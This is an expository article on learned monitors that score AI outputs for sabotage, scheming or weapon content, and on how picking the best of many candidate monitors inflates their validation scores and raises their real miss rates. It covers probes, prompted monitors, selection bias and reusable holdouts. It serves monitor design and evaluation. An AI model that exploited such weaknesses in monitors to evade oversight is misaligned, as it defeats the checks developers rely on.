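# Overfitting and evasion of AI-output monitors chosen by search

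## What a learned monitor is and how a search chooses one

A learned monitor is a classifier that scores the inputs, outputs or internal state of an AI system. A high score means that the system is probably doing something its developer does not want, such as writing instructions for a weapon, sabotaging a task or leaving a security hole in code. The scoring rule comes from labelled examples, or from a language model that follows a written instruction, rather than being written by hand. When the score passes a set level, the developer's software can cut off the reply, send the exchange to a slower and better monitor, or queue it for a person to read.

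Developers usually search for a monitor by building many versions, called candidates, scoring them all on the same labelled data and keeping the top scorer. A candidate can score highest by chance, or because it relies on a quirk in how people collected the examples. Such a monitor has overfitted to the data used to select it. In use, it misses more unwanted outputs than developers would expect from its score, and it may be easier to evade, meaning that unwanted outputs come to score below the alarm level.

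### Three kinds of monitor

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of the model under watch, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at every layer for every token (a word or part of a word). The plainest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and σ squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed x in the course of its normal work, so the probe adds only the multiplication. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who build monitors for Anthropic's Claude models, do the sum in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B, which they count as 46 layers of 4,096 numbers. That makes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current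 standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A fine-tuned text classifier is a separate language model, usually smaller than the one it watches, that the developer has trained further on labelled text to give a verdict. It has to process every token of the prompt, the reply or both itself, so the compute it needs depends on its size. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that four sizes of classifier use about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the watched model. They give 0.1% for a plain probe, but call that figure illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the architecture. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the system they set out to make cheaper, the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

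The remaining kind, the prompted monitor, is a general-purpose language model given an instruction such as "rate how suspicious this transcript is". It needs no training of its own. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses prompted monitors to look for scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues goals its users did not give it. The monitor receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It writes its reasoning and then a score from 1 to 10. Prompted monitors are the expensive option, because a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the whole system (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

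*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) gives a prompted monitor, a fine-tuned monitor and a probe different inputs for the same task, which is to detect whether a hint planted in a problem steered a model's answer. The prompted monitor gets the problem, the hint and the response. The fine-tuned monitor gets the hinted question, the visible response and any other evidence the watched model leaves behind. The probe gets a sequence of activations from each layer.

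A monitor can perform well with little compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes performed comparably to medium-sized prompted or fine-tuned monitors with about a millionth of the compute. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also reports that probes were competitive with two text monitors on replies from a 32-billion-parameter model, while adding much less compute.

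Developers also combine different kinds of monitor. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) append a question to the passage ("Does the passage contain violence?") and train a probe on the activations at the last token. This requires an extra pass through the model but fewer labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a production system in which a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned classifier.

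### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose a monitor scores ten outputs, which people have already labelled.

| Label | Scores |
|---|---|
| Unwanted (4) | 0.92, 0.81, 0.64, 0.35 |
| Acceptable (6) | 0.70, 0.42, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.08 |

The threshold is the score above which the monitor flags an output. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four unwanted outputs and one of the six acceptable ones. The false negative rate, the share of unwanted outputs it misses, is 25%. The false positive rate, the share of acceptable outputs it flags, is about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then also misses the unwanted output that scored 0.64. The false negative rate rises to 50% and the false positive rate falls to 0%.

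AUROC measures how well the scores order the examples, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random unwanted example scores above a random acceptable one. The four unwanted and six acceptable outputs here form 24 pairs. The unwanted outputs at 0.92 and 0.81 score above all six acceptable ones, the one at 0.64 scores above five, and the one at 0.35 scores above four. The unwanted output therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1. AUROC is also the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of unwanted outputs caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.

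Developers care about the far left of that curve, where the false positive rate is low, because a service that sends out a million harmless replies a day and flags 1% of them has 10,000 false alarms a day. In their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Storf and colleagues use partial AUROC, which counts only the area where the false positive rate is below 20% and rescales it so that a perfect monitor gets 1 and guessing gets 0.1.

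These stricter measures suit deployment better, but they depend on fewer examples, the few acceptable outputs with the highest scores. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test set has 149 unwanted passages and 373 acceptable ones, which give 55,577 pairs for an AUROC. The set is too small to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, since a single false alarm is already 0.27%. A search that maximises a measure based on so few examples is more likely to choose a monitor that scored well by chance.

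### What a search varies

The first choice is which layer of the language model the monitor reads. Models have dozens of layers, and theory does not predict which one carries the signal. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers in nine models and found that the best layer ranged from 25% of the way up (layer 8 of 32) to 96% (layer 27 of 28). In two models of the same family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the best layers were 75% and 57% of the way up. Some of this variation may be luck, because each best layer was the top scorer in a small search.

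The next choice is which token positions to use and how to pool them, meaning how to turn one list of numbers per token into a single score for the whole text. A probe can use only the last token, average over all tokens or take the maximum. The evidence on which works best is conflicting. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.952 and averaging over all tokens gave 0.853. But *Grounding Probes* (2026), which studied hallucination detection, found that averaging over the response beat single positions in all 28 combinations of layer and model it tried. Because results conflict, a developer tries every option on the task at hand.

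The choice of features is also part of the search. A probe can take raw activations or the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Tillman and Mossing use an autoencoder with about 512,000 features and keep the 1,000 whose averages differ most between the two classes, after trying other numbers. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) build each monitor from an average of 3.8 features out of roughly 16,000. There are more than 10^15 ways to pick four features from 16,000. No algorithm scores every combination, but the search still uses the data to select from a pool of that size.

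Regularisation is a penalty on large weights, which keeps a probe from fitting noise in its training examples. Its strength is usually written as a constant C, and a smaller C means a heavier penalty. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) sweeps C from 10^-3 to 10^4. The architecture can be a linear probe, a small neural network or an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Probes with hidden layers also depend on the random seed that sets their starting weights, and Kramár and colleagues train each of theirs from 100 seeds. For a prompted monitor, the main choices are the wording of the prompt and the language model behind it. Every kind of monitor also needs a threshold, which is another choice the search makes if it is set from data.

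Each setting added to a search multiplies the number of candidates. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, ran an ordinary sweep for a probe that detects vulnerable code, varying the layer, the pooling method (four options) and C (three values). On a model with 28 layers, sweeping every layer gives 28 × 4 × 3 = 336 candidates. Widening C to the eight powers of ten from 10^-3 to 10^4 raises the count to 896. Adding two small neural networks as alternatives to the linear probe, with five seeds each, brings it to 896 + 2 × 896 × 5 = 9,856, still using only ordinary options. Many of these candidates are near-copies because neighbouring layers hold similar information, so the count overstates the variety.

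Searches over probes get this big because the developer can compute the activations once, store them and train thousands of small classifiers on the stored copy. With prompted monitors, each candidate needs a new model call for every transcript. Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts on 3 language models, and running those 45 candidates on 1,000 transcripts would take 45,000 calls to a frontier model. A developer can also reduce the number of candidates by searching in stages. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first picked the five best layers with everything else held fixed, then tried every combination of three architectures and three ways of using the tokens on those layers. For a 28-layer model, this takes 73 candidates instead of the 252 in the full grid.

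### Training, validation and test data

A careful developer splits the labelled data into training, validation and test sets. The developer fits each candidate's weights on the training set, then uses the validation set to choose a candidate and set the threshold. The developer uses the test set only at the end, to score the chosen monitor.

When data are scarce, cross-validation can replace a separate validation set. The developer splits the training data into, say, five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been scored once. How the data are split matters. Wiryadi keeps all the code from one repository on the same side of every split, because otherwise a probe could do well by recognising a project from its training data.

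His results put the winner's cross-validation score next to its score on 152 held-out samples, for five models that supplied the activations.

| Model | Winner's AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.846 | 0.787 |

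The average falls from 0.840 to 0.814. With 152 samples, each held-out figure is uncertain by several hundredths, and two of the five scores rose, so the table is weak evidence for any particular size of drop. Still, a developer who used the middle column to choose a model would have picked one of the two worst performers on the held-out data.

People vary in how strictly they keep the three roles apart. *Grounding Probes* chose its regularisation from 11 values using only the training split and scored the test set once. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on monitors for agents, is stricter for one of its benchmarks, using neither calibration nor test performance to choose any layer, pooling, feature or threshold. Tillman and Mossing describe an 80/20 split into training and test data and mention no third split for their sweeps. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of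 classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they picked the mixing weight that did best on the test set. This oracle choice gives an upper limit on performance rather than an estimate of it. The effect is probably small, since they report that equal weights do nearly as well for their best pair.

### Three ways the choice goes wrong

A search can find the best candidate and still overestimate its performance. Among candidates of similar quality, the one with the highest validation score is likely to have benefited from luck, and the amount by which that score exceeds its true performance is called selection bias. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) shows such a gap in prompt search for general question-answering tasks. Over 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points on validation data and by 5.2 on test data. Luck in selection may not explain the whole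 gap, because the optimiser also used the validation examples as feedback while it rewrote the prompts. An inflated score is harmful when people rely on it to make decisions, such as how much human review to keep.

The search can also choose the wrong monitor. If one candidate has a true AUROC of 0.90 and another 0.88, a few unlucky examples can reverse their ranking, and the developer then deploys the worse one. The deployed monitor is worse than it could have been, but the difference can be small even when its score is badly inflated, because the candidates may all be about equally good.

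The last failure is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not the behaviour of interest. If all the sabotage transcripts came from one generator that tends to write long file names, a monitor that responds to long file names will score very well. Its validation score may accurately measure its performance on data of that kind.

More validation data reduce the inflation, because each candidate's score moves closer to its true value and the search has less noise to select for. They also make the search less likely to choose the wrong candidate, because the noise shrinks while the real differences between candidates stay the same. They don't fix a shortcut, because new examples collected in the same way contain it too.

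Storf and colleagues tuned their monitors on synthetic transcripts and tested them on 7,500 realistic ones, in which agents ran real code. In a preliminary study, the ranking of prompts changed little beyond about 1,000 synthetic transcripts. Further rewriting of the best prompts, with one exception, brought no significant gain on the realistic transcripts and sometimes made results worse. The rewritten prompts seemed to rely increasingly on oddities of the synthetic data. Those oddities may not be the whole explanation, since a monitor tuned on 1,000 transcripts from the realistic environments reached a partial AUROC of only 0.81, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the best monitors chosen on synthetic data.

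## Why the best validation score is too high

A monitor's validation score is its true performance plus noise that depends on which examples happened to land in the validation set. True performance is the score the monitor would get on an endless supply of similar examples. If a developer fixes one monitor in advance and scores it once, the score is unbiased. But the highest of many such scores is too high on average, as *BRIDGE* (2026) explains in a discussion of updates to clinical models. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006).

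### How far the winner's score exceeds the truth

Suppose that several monitors have the same true accuracy, and that a separate coin toss decides whether each one's validation score is 3 points too high or 3 points too low. With one monitor, the average error is zero. With two, the higher score is too low only if both scores are too low, which happens one time in four. The other three times it is 3 points too high, so on average it is 1.5 points too high. With ten monitors, the highest score is on average almost 3 points too high.

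Real noise has no such ceiling. For accuracy measured on n independent examples, it roughly follows a normal curve with standard error

s = √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the true accuracy. The chance of a normal variable landing more than z standard errors above its mean falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Among K candidates, the luckiest should land about where that chance has dropped to 1/K, and solving e^(−z²/2) = 1/K gives z = √(2 ln K). The winner of K equally good candidates should therefore score about

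p + s·√(2 ln K)

There is a short proof that the average excess can't be larger than this, which de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) give in a more general form in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*. Write ε₁ to ε_K for the noise in each score, and let θ be any positive number. The largest noise is one of the K, so

e^(θ·max ε) ≤ e^(θε₁) + … + e^(θε_K)

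With normal noise, each term on the right averages e^(θ²s²/2), and the whole right side averages K times that. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Taking logarithms and dividing by θ therefore gives

average of max ε ≤ (ln K)/θ + θs²/2

The right side is smallest at θ = √(2 ln K)/s, where it equals s·√(2 ln K). The proof doesn't require the candidates' errors to be independent, so the limit also holds for similar candidates.

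If 100 monitors each have a true accuracy of 80% and are scored on 200 examples, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points. The formula puts the best score √(2 ln 100), or 3.03, standard errors above the true accuracy, at 88.6%. This is too high for a search of this size, because the largest of 100 independent normal draws is on average only 2.51 standard errors above the mean, which puts the best score at about 87%.

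| Candidates | √(2 ln K) | Exact average lead, in standard errors | Winner's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 84.4% |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.25 | 86.4% |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 87.1% |
| 2,500 | 3.96 | 3.50 | 89.9% |

With 2,500 candidates, the winner appears to be wrong on one example in ten but is actually wrong on one in five. (The normal curve slightly overestimates the winner's score. Exact binomial probabilities give 86.8% for 100 candidates and 89.3% for 2,500.) The first ten candidates raise the winner's score by 4.4 points, and the next 2,490 raise it by another 5.5. Going from 100 candidates to 2,500 adds less than 3 points, and going to the 9,856 candidates of the ordinary probe sweep counted earlier would add about one more point.

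Adding validation examples narrows the gap between the best validation score and true accuracy faster than shrinking the search does. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve the gap. With 800 examples, the best of 2,500 candidates would appear to score 84.9%. To get the same figure with 200 examples, the developer would have to cut the search to about 15 candidates.

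### Candidates that make the same mistakes

The figures in the table assume that chance affects each candidate's score independently. In a real search, the developer scores all candidates on the same validation examples, so an unusually easy set raises every score together and doesn't help one candidate beat another.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the noise in any two candidates' scores has correlation ρ. Each noise term then splits into two parts,

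ε_k = s·(√ρ·C + √(1−ρ)·D_k)

where C is common to all candidates and D_k belongs to candidate k alone. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. When the developer takes the maximum, C comes along whoever wins, and it averages to zero. Only the D parts compete, so the gap is √(1−ρ) times what it would be for independent candidates. At ρ = 0.5 the winner of 100 in the example shows 85.0% instead of 87.1%. At ρ = 0.9 it shows 82.2%, and even the winner of 2,500 shows only 83.1%.

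A developer can work out ρ for two monitors from the number of examples on which exactly one of them is right. If both have 80% accuracy and their errors are independent, this happens on 32% of examples, or 64 out of 200. If it happens on only about 6 out of 200, ρ is 0.9. Probes on neighbouring layers could easily agree that closely, but a probe and a prompted monitor probably would not. The formula assumes the same ρ for every pair, so it is only approximate for a search that mixes different kinds of monitors. In such a search, the gap depends more on the number of distinct groups of candidates than on the total number of candidates.

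Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much it helps to score every candidate on the same examples. They ran one 7-billion-parameter language model under eight combinations of prompt and sampling settings on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and treated accuracy on all 4,000 as the true accuracy. They then repeatedly drew small samples of these questions and picked the setting with the highest score. The winner's score exceeded the true accuracy of the best setting by an average of 3.09 points when all eight settings answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.87 points when each setting got its own eight questions, for the same total of 64. Using eight questions instead of 64 raises the standard error by a factor of 2.8, and most of the remaining difference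 comes from losing the noise that settings share when they answer the same questions. Searches over stored activations already score every probe on the same examples, so they get this benefit without any change.

Zhang and Zhao (2026) provide a second measurement in *Winning by Peeking*, which examines their own software for finding the best model to predict one column of a data table. The software had mistakenly been choosing the winner by test-set score and then reporting that same score. With about 40 candidates per search, s·√(2 ln K) came to 1.30 accuracy points, but the measured inflation was only 0.27. Part of the gap is because the formula is loose at K = 40; a tighter estimate is about 1.03. If correlation explained all the rest, ρ would have to be about 0.93, but real differences in accuracy between the candidates probably explain some of it.

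The bias of 0.27 points was larger than the software's median lead over its better competitor, which was 0.10 points. On 104 datasets, Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches with and without separate validation data for choosing the winner. Using separate data cut the share of datasets on which the software came first from 37.5% to 32.7%.

### A guarantee for every candidate at once

The expected maximum is an average, and any one search can be luckier than that. The union bound limits how far wrong the scores can go in nearly all searches. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For one candidate fixed in advance and n independent examples, the chance that measured accuracy misses true accuracy by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. For K candidates, then,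 the chance that any score misses by more than t is at most 2K·e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score lies within t of its true accuracy, and that includes the winner's.

For 200 examples and δ = 5%, t is 9.6 points for a single candidate, 14.4 for 100 and 17.0 for 2,500. If the best of 100 candidates scores 87%, its true accuracy is therefore at least about 73%. This is correct in the example above, where the true accuracy was 80%, but not very informative. The bound is more useful for planning. To guarantee that every score is within 2 points of the true accuracy, a developer needs about 4,600 examples for one candidate and about 14,400, roughly three times as many, for 2,500.

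The bound also limits how much accuracy is lost by choosing the wrong candidate. If every score is within t of the truth, the winner's true accuracy is at most 2t below that of the best candidate. The bound holds however accurate the candidates are and however they are correlated. Viakhirev and colleagues prove limits on the average excess that make no assumption about the shape of the noise, either. But for candidates with similar noise and nonnegative correlation, their limit grows roughly as √K standard errors instead of √(ln K). With 100 candidates and a standard error of 2.8 points, it would allow an excess of 28 points, so it is practical only for short lists.

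The guarantee has conditions that searches for monitors often break. K must count every candidate that the validation data could have selected, including those the search never scored. If validation scores guide a choice of four features out of 16,000, K is above 10^15 and t is 31 points for 200 examples, even if the algorithm tried only a few thousand combinations. K must also be fixed before the developer sees any scores, which is no longer the case once one round of results decides what to try next. The examples must be independent draws from the data the monitor will be used on. Twenty near-copies of one transcript don't count as twenty examples, and adding examples doesn't fix a shortcut they all share. The formula is for accuracy and other averages over single examples. AUROC is an average over pairs, and the same example appears in many pairs, so replacing n with the number of pairs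 would make the guarantee far too strong.

### Errors too rare to appear in the validation set

The normal curve poorly describes the noise in very low false positive rates, which are the rates developers need. A rate can't fall below zero and an accuracy can't exceed 100%, so luck can improve a score that is already good by only a little. Viakhirev and colleagues tested three groups of eight classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate. With eight examples per classifier, a normal model predicted that the winner's score would be 7.6 to 7.9 percentage points too high, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4. Even an excess that small can make a monitor that makes errors appear to make none.

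Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of acceptable outputs, and a developer tests it on 1,000 of them. On average it raises five false alarms. The chance that it raises none is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so for a single monitor a clean result would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. Now suppose the developer tests 500 such monitors with independent errors. The chance that at least one raises no false alarm is

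1 − (1 − 0.0067)^500 ≈ 96%

On average three of the 500 will have a clean record. The search will pick one of them if it looks for the lowest false positive rate, and the developer will see a monitor with no false alarms in 1,000 tries. On a service that sends a million acceptable replies a day, it will raise 5,000 false alarms a day. (The normal approximation breaks down altogether here. It predicts that the luckiest monitor will have a false positive rate of −0.18%.)

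A clean record is weaker evidence when the monitor was chosen from many candidates. For one monitor fixed in advance, zero false alarms in 1,000 examples rules out a true rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the monitor is the best of 500, the union bound divides the 5% risk of error equally among them, leaving 0.01% for each. The clean record then rules out only rates above 0.92%, so it no longer excludes the true rate of 0.5%, as the first calculation would have.

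Correlation between monitors also reduces this effect. If all 500 monitors were copies of one, the chance of a clean record would be 0.7%, and with 100 independent groups of copies it would be 49%. But the most reliable remedy is to use more acceptable examples, because a monitor's chance of a clean record by luck falls exponentially with their number. With 2,000 examples instead of 1,000, the chance that any of the 500 independent monitors has a clean record drops from 96% to about 2%.

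### An inflated score and a worse choice

In the MMLU-Pro experiment with 64 shared questions, Viakhirev and colleagues measured both the inflation of the winner's score and the accuracy lost by picking a worse candidate. The winner's score was 3.09 points above the best setting's accuracy, and the winner's true accuracy was 0.44 points below the best setting's, so the score overstated the winner's own accuracy by 3.53 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on picking treatments from randomised experiments, also separates a comparison with the truly best option from a comparison with the chosen option's own true value. Someone about to deploy a monitor needs the second comparison, because it concerns the monitor that will run.

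The inflation is largest when all candidates are equally good, in which case it doesn't matter which one is chosen. It shrinks as their true values become more different. Smith and Winkler found this in simulations. Their correction to the article (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the numbers because of an error in the code, but the pattern held.

The loss from a bad choice depends on how many mediocre candidates there are alongside the good ones. Suppose one monitor has a true accuracy of 85%, the others have 80%, and the developer scores them all on 200 examples with independent errors. With nine others, the better monitor gets the highest score about 60% of the time. With 2,499 others, it does so about 3% of the time, because the luckiest of them scores around 90%. The developer then discards the 85% monitor and deploys an 80% one, believing its accuracy is 90%. Shared examples help here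 as well. If two monitors have true accuracies of 82% and 80%, the worse one scores higher about 30% of the time when their errors are independent and about 5% of the time when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.9.

In machine learning, the argument that a search can overfit its own selection score goes back to Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. Statisticians had discussed parts of it before. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, list earlier work from 1980 onwards, and Cawley and Talbot claim as new only their demonstration of how large the effects are in practice. They separate the error in a selection score into bias, a consistent error in one direction, and variance, the scatter from one sample of data to another. Adding 5 points to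 every candidate's score doesn't change the ranking, but scatter can. A somewhat biased score with little scatter can therefore be better for choosing between candidates than an unbiased score with a lot, although researchers had mostly worried about bias.

Cawley and Talbot tested this on 13 standard datasets with two versions of the same classifier, tuning both to minimise a cross-validation error. The simple version has one setting that controls how quickly the influence of a training example fades with distance, and the flexible version has a separate such setting for every input feature. Both also have a regularisation setting. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so the best possible flexible classifier can't be worse than the best simple one. But on 8 of the 13 datasets, the flexible version had a lower cross-validation error and a higher error rate on test data,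 because tuning the extra settings had fitted them to chance patterns in the sample. The worst case was a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, where the cross-validation error was 42.6 for the simple version and 37.0 for the flexible one, while the test error rate rose from 16.7% to 22.8%.

This was a loss of real performance, much larger than the 0.44 points in the MMLU-Pro experiment. The difference makes sense because Viakhirev and colleagues chose from a list of eight, while Cawley and Talbot ran an optimiser over up to about 60 continuous settings at once, which can fit noise far more closely than choosing from a short list.

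Cawley and Talbot also measured the inflation separately, with only two settings to tune. In the first procedure, they tuned on all the data and then cross-validated with those settings fixed. In the second, they tuned again inside each fold, so no example could influence the settings of the classifier it tested. The first procedure gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest gap was on breast cancer data, where three kinds of classifier differed by only 0.22 points under the second procedure, so a researcher who used the first procedure for just one of them could easily have picked the wrong classifier as the best.

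### When the bias builds up

The February 2026 paper by de la Pena and colleagues breaks the expected maximum into contributions from single validation examples. Imagine that the examples arrive one at a time and that each candidate keeps a running total of correct answers, minus the number its true accuracy would predict. A developer could commit to the current leader now, or see one more example and then pick. The second option is worth slightly more, because the lead may change hands in a lucky direction. Its extra value, averaged over what the next example might be, is the selection premium:

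premium = average of max(u_k + Y_k) − max(u_k)

where u_k is candidate k's total so far and Y_k is what the next example adds to it. Summing the premiums over all n examples gives exactly the expected maximum of the final totals.

The premium is largest when all candidates are tied and zero when the leader is so far ahead that the next example cannot change who leads. If the noise is normal and the candidates are equally good, the premium at example i is proportional to √i − √(i−1). It falls to 41% of its first value at the second example and below 10% by the 26th, regardless of how many candidates there are or how correlated they are. In large samples, the first quarter of the data contributes half of the total bias, and the first 1% contributes a tenth.

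When the candidates are equally good, though, the total bias, counted in correct answers, keeps growing because no candidate ever takes a permanent lead. With 100 independent monitors that are each 80% accurate, the highest scorer gets about 7 more correct answers than expected after 50 examples, 14 more after 200 and 28 more after 800. The bias in accuracy still shrinks, from 14 percentage points to 7 to 3.5, because the number of examples grows faster than the total bias. De la Pena and colleagues also write that the bias accumulates mainly in about the first √n examples. That is too strong for this case, because their own theorem implies that the first 100 of 10,000 examples contribute only a tenth of the total bias.

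The bias effectively stops growing when one candidate is truly better than the rest. Suppose one monitor has a true accuracy of 90% and 99 others have 80%. After n examples, the better monitor leads a typical one of the others by about n/10 correct answers, but chance has put the highest-scoring of the 99 about √n answers above its expected total. After 25 examples, that monitor is usually ahead of the better one. After 100 the two are about level, and after 400 the better monitor leads by around 20 answers. From then on, another example almost never changes the leader, and the winner's score is a nearly unbiased estimate of its true accuracy. De la Pena and colleagues prove that differences in true performance can only reduce the amount by which the top score exceeds the best candidate's true performance.

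A sweep over probes is likely to stay in the early phase for a long time, because many of the probes are nearly identical. For example, if two probes are each about 80% accurate but give different answers on 3% of examples, and one is truly better by half a percentage point, it takes about 5,000 validation examples for that gap to equal two standard errors of the difference between their scores.

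## What happens when the same held-out data are used again and again

The union bound requires a list of candidates fixed in advance, but a developer may use scores from a held-out set to decide what to try next, then score the new candidates on the same set. This is called adaptive reuse. For example, a developer may score some probes, notice that the middle layers did best, try new pooling methods on those layers and then combine the winners. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a classifier built with knowledge of earlier scores is no longer independent of the data behind those scores.

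The bound still holds under some adaptive reuse. If the developer chooses only from a list fixed in advance, such as the 9,856 probes in the sweep counted earlier, the bound covers the whole list at once, and the order of testing doesn't matter. The bound fails when the developer uses earlier scores to create a candidate that was not on the list.

### A good score from coin tosses

Suppose 500 classifiers label 1,000 validation examples by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and the standard error of its score is 1.58 points. The developer inverts every classifier that scores below 50%, so a score of 48% becomes 52%. The original scores are approximately normally distributed and lie on average 0.80 standard errors, or 1.26 points, from 50%, so after the inversion the classifiers score 51.26% on average.

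The developer then takes a majority vote. On a typical validation example, about 256.3 of the 500 votes are correct, compared with 250 expected by chance. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of √500/2, or 11.2, so its average is 0.56 standard deviations above 250. A normal variable with that average and standard deviation exceeds 250 about 71% of the time, so the majority vote scores about 71% on the validation labels. On new data, each vote is still equally likely to be right or wrong, so the majority vote scores 50%.

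For K classifiers and n examples, the vote's validation accuracy is about

Φ(√(2K/(πn)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable falls less than z standard deviations above its mean.

| Validation examples | Best single classifier of 500 | Majority vote of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 62.4% | 92.7% |
| 1,000 | 54.8% | 71.4% |
| 10,000 | 51.5% | 57.1% |

For 501 classifiers fixed in advance and 1,000 examples, the union bound puts every score within 7.0 points of the truth with 95% confidence. The vote's score is 21 points off, but the vote was not fixed in advance. It is one of 2^500 votes that the developer could have ended up with, depending on which classifiers needed inverting. Counting all of them widens the bound to 42 points, which is valid but too wide to be useful.

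*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a similar vote to attack competition leaderboards and proves that the resulting inflation grows at least as fast as √(K/n). With a fixed list, inflation grows only as √(ln(K)/n).

An analyst can overfit held-out data by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. Cross-validation wouldn't have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same examples to choose the features and score the result.

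### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can do anything with the training data but sees the holdout data only through the program's answers. For each candidate, Thresholdout works as follows:

1. It computes the candidate's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which is slightly randomised, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
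3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any one holdout example barely changes the probability of any answer. Anything the analyst later builds from the answers has the same property, so it can't depend much on particular examples. The majority vote relied on differences of about one point, which the threshold and the noise hide.

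With high probability, every answer is within a tolerance τ of the truth, as long as fewer than B candidates have training scores that are off by more than τ/2. The number of holdout examples needed for m candidates grows as ln(m)/τ², as for a fixed list, but with an extra factor that depends on B. The number of candidates can therefore be exponential in the size of the holdout set if few of them overfit the training data.

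The theorem's constants are so large that, for 1,000 candidates, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, it requires about 69 million holdout examples. A fixed list of 1,000 candidates would need about 2,100. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's settings for direct use, and in their experiment they used a threshold of 4 points and much less noise. These settings prevented the false 63% with 10,000 holdout examples. When they made 20 of the features weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

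A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit a few hundred training examples perfectly, so its training score is near 100% regardless of how well it works on new data. Almost every candidate would then use up some of the budget. The theorem allows any other estimate in place of the training score, so a developer could use a cross-validation score from the training data.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions where participants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the margin. If the margin is one point and the best score so far is 85%, submissions that score 60% and 85.7% both get the answer "85%", while one that scores 86.4% gets "86%".

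The proof counts the possible histories of a search. With a margin η, the best score can improve only about 1/η times, so a short list of when it improved and to what value describes everything the participant has learned. Each history determines the next submission, so the union bound can cover every submission that any history could produce, not just those the participant made.

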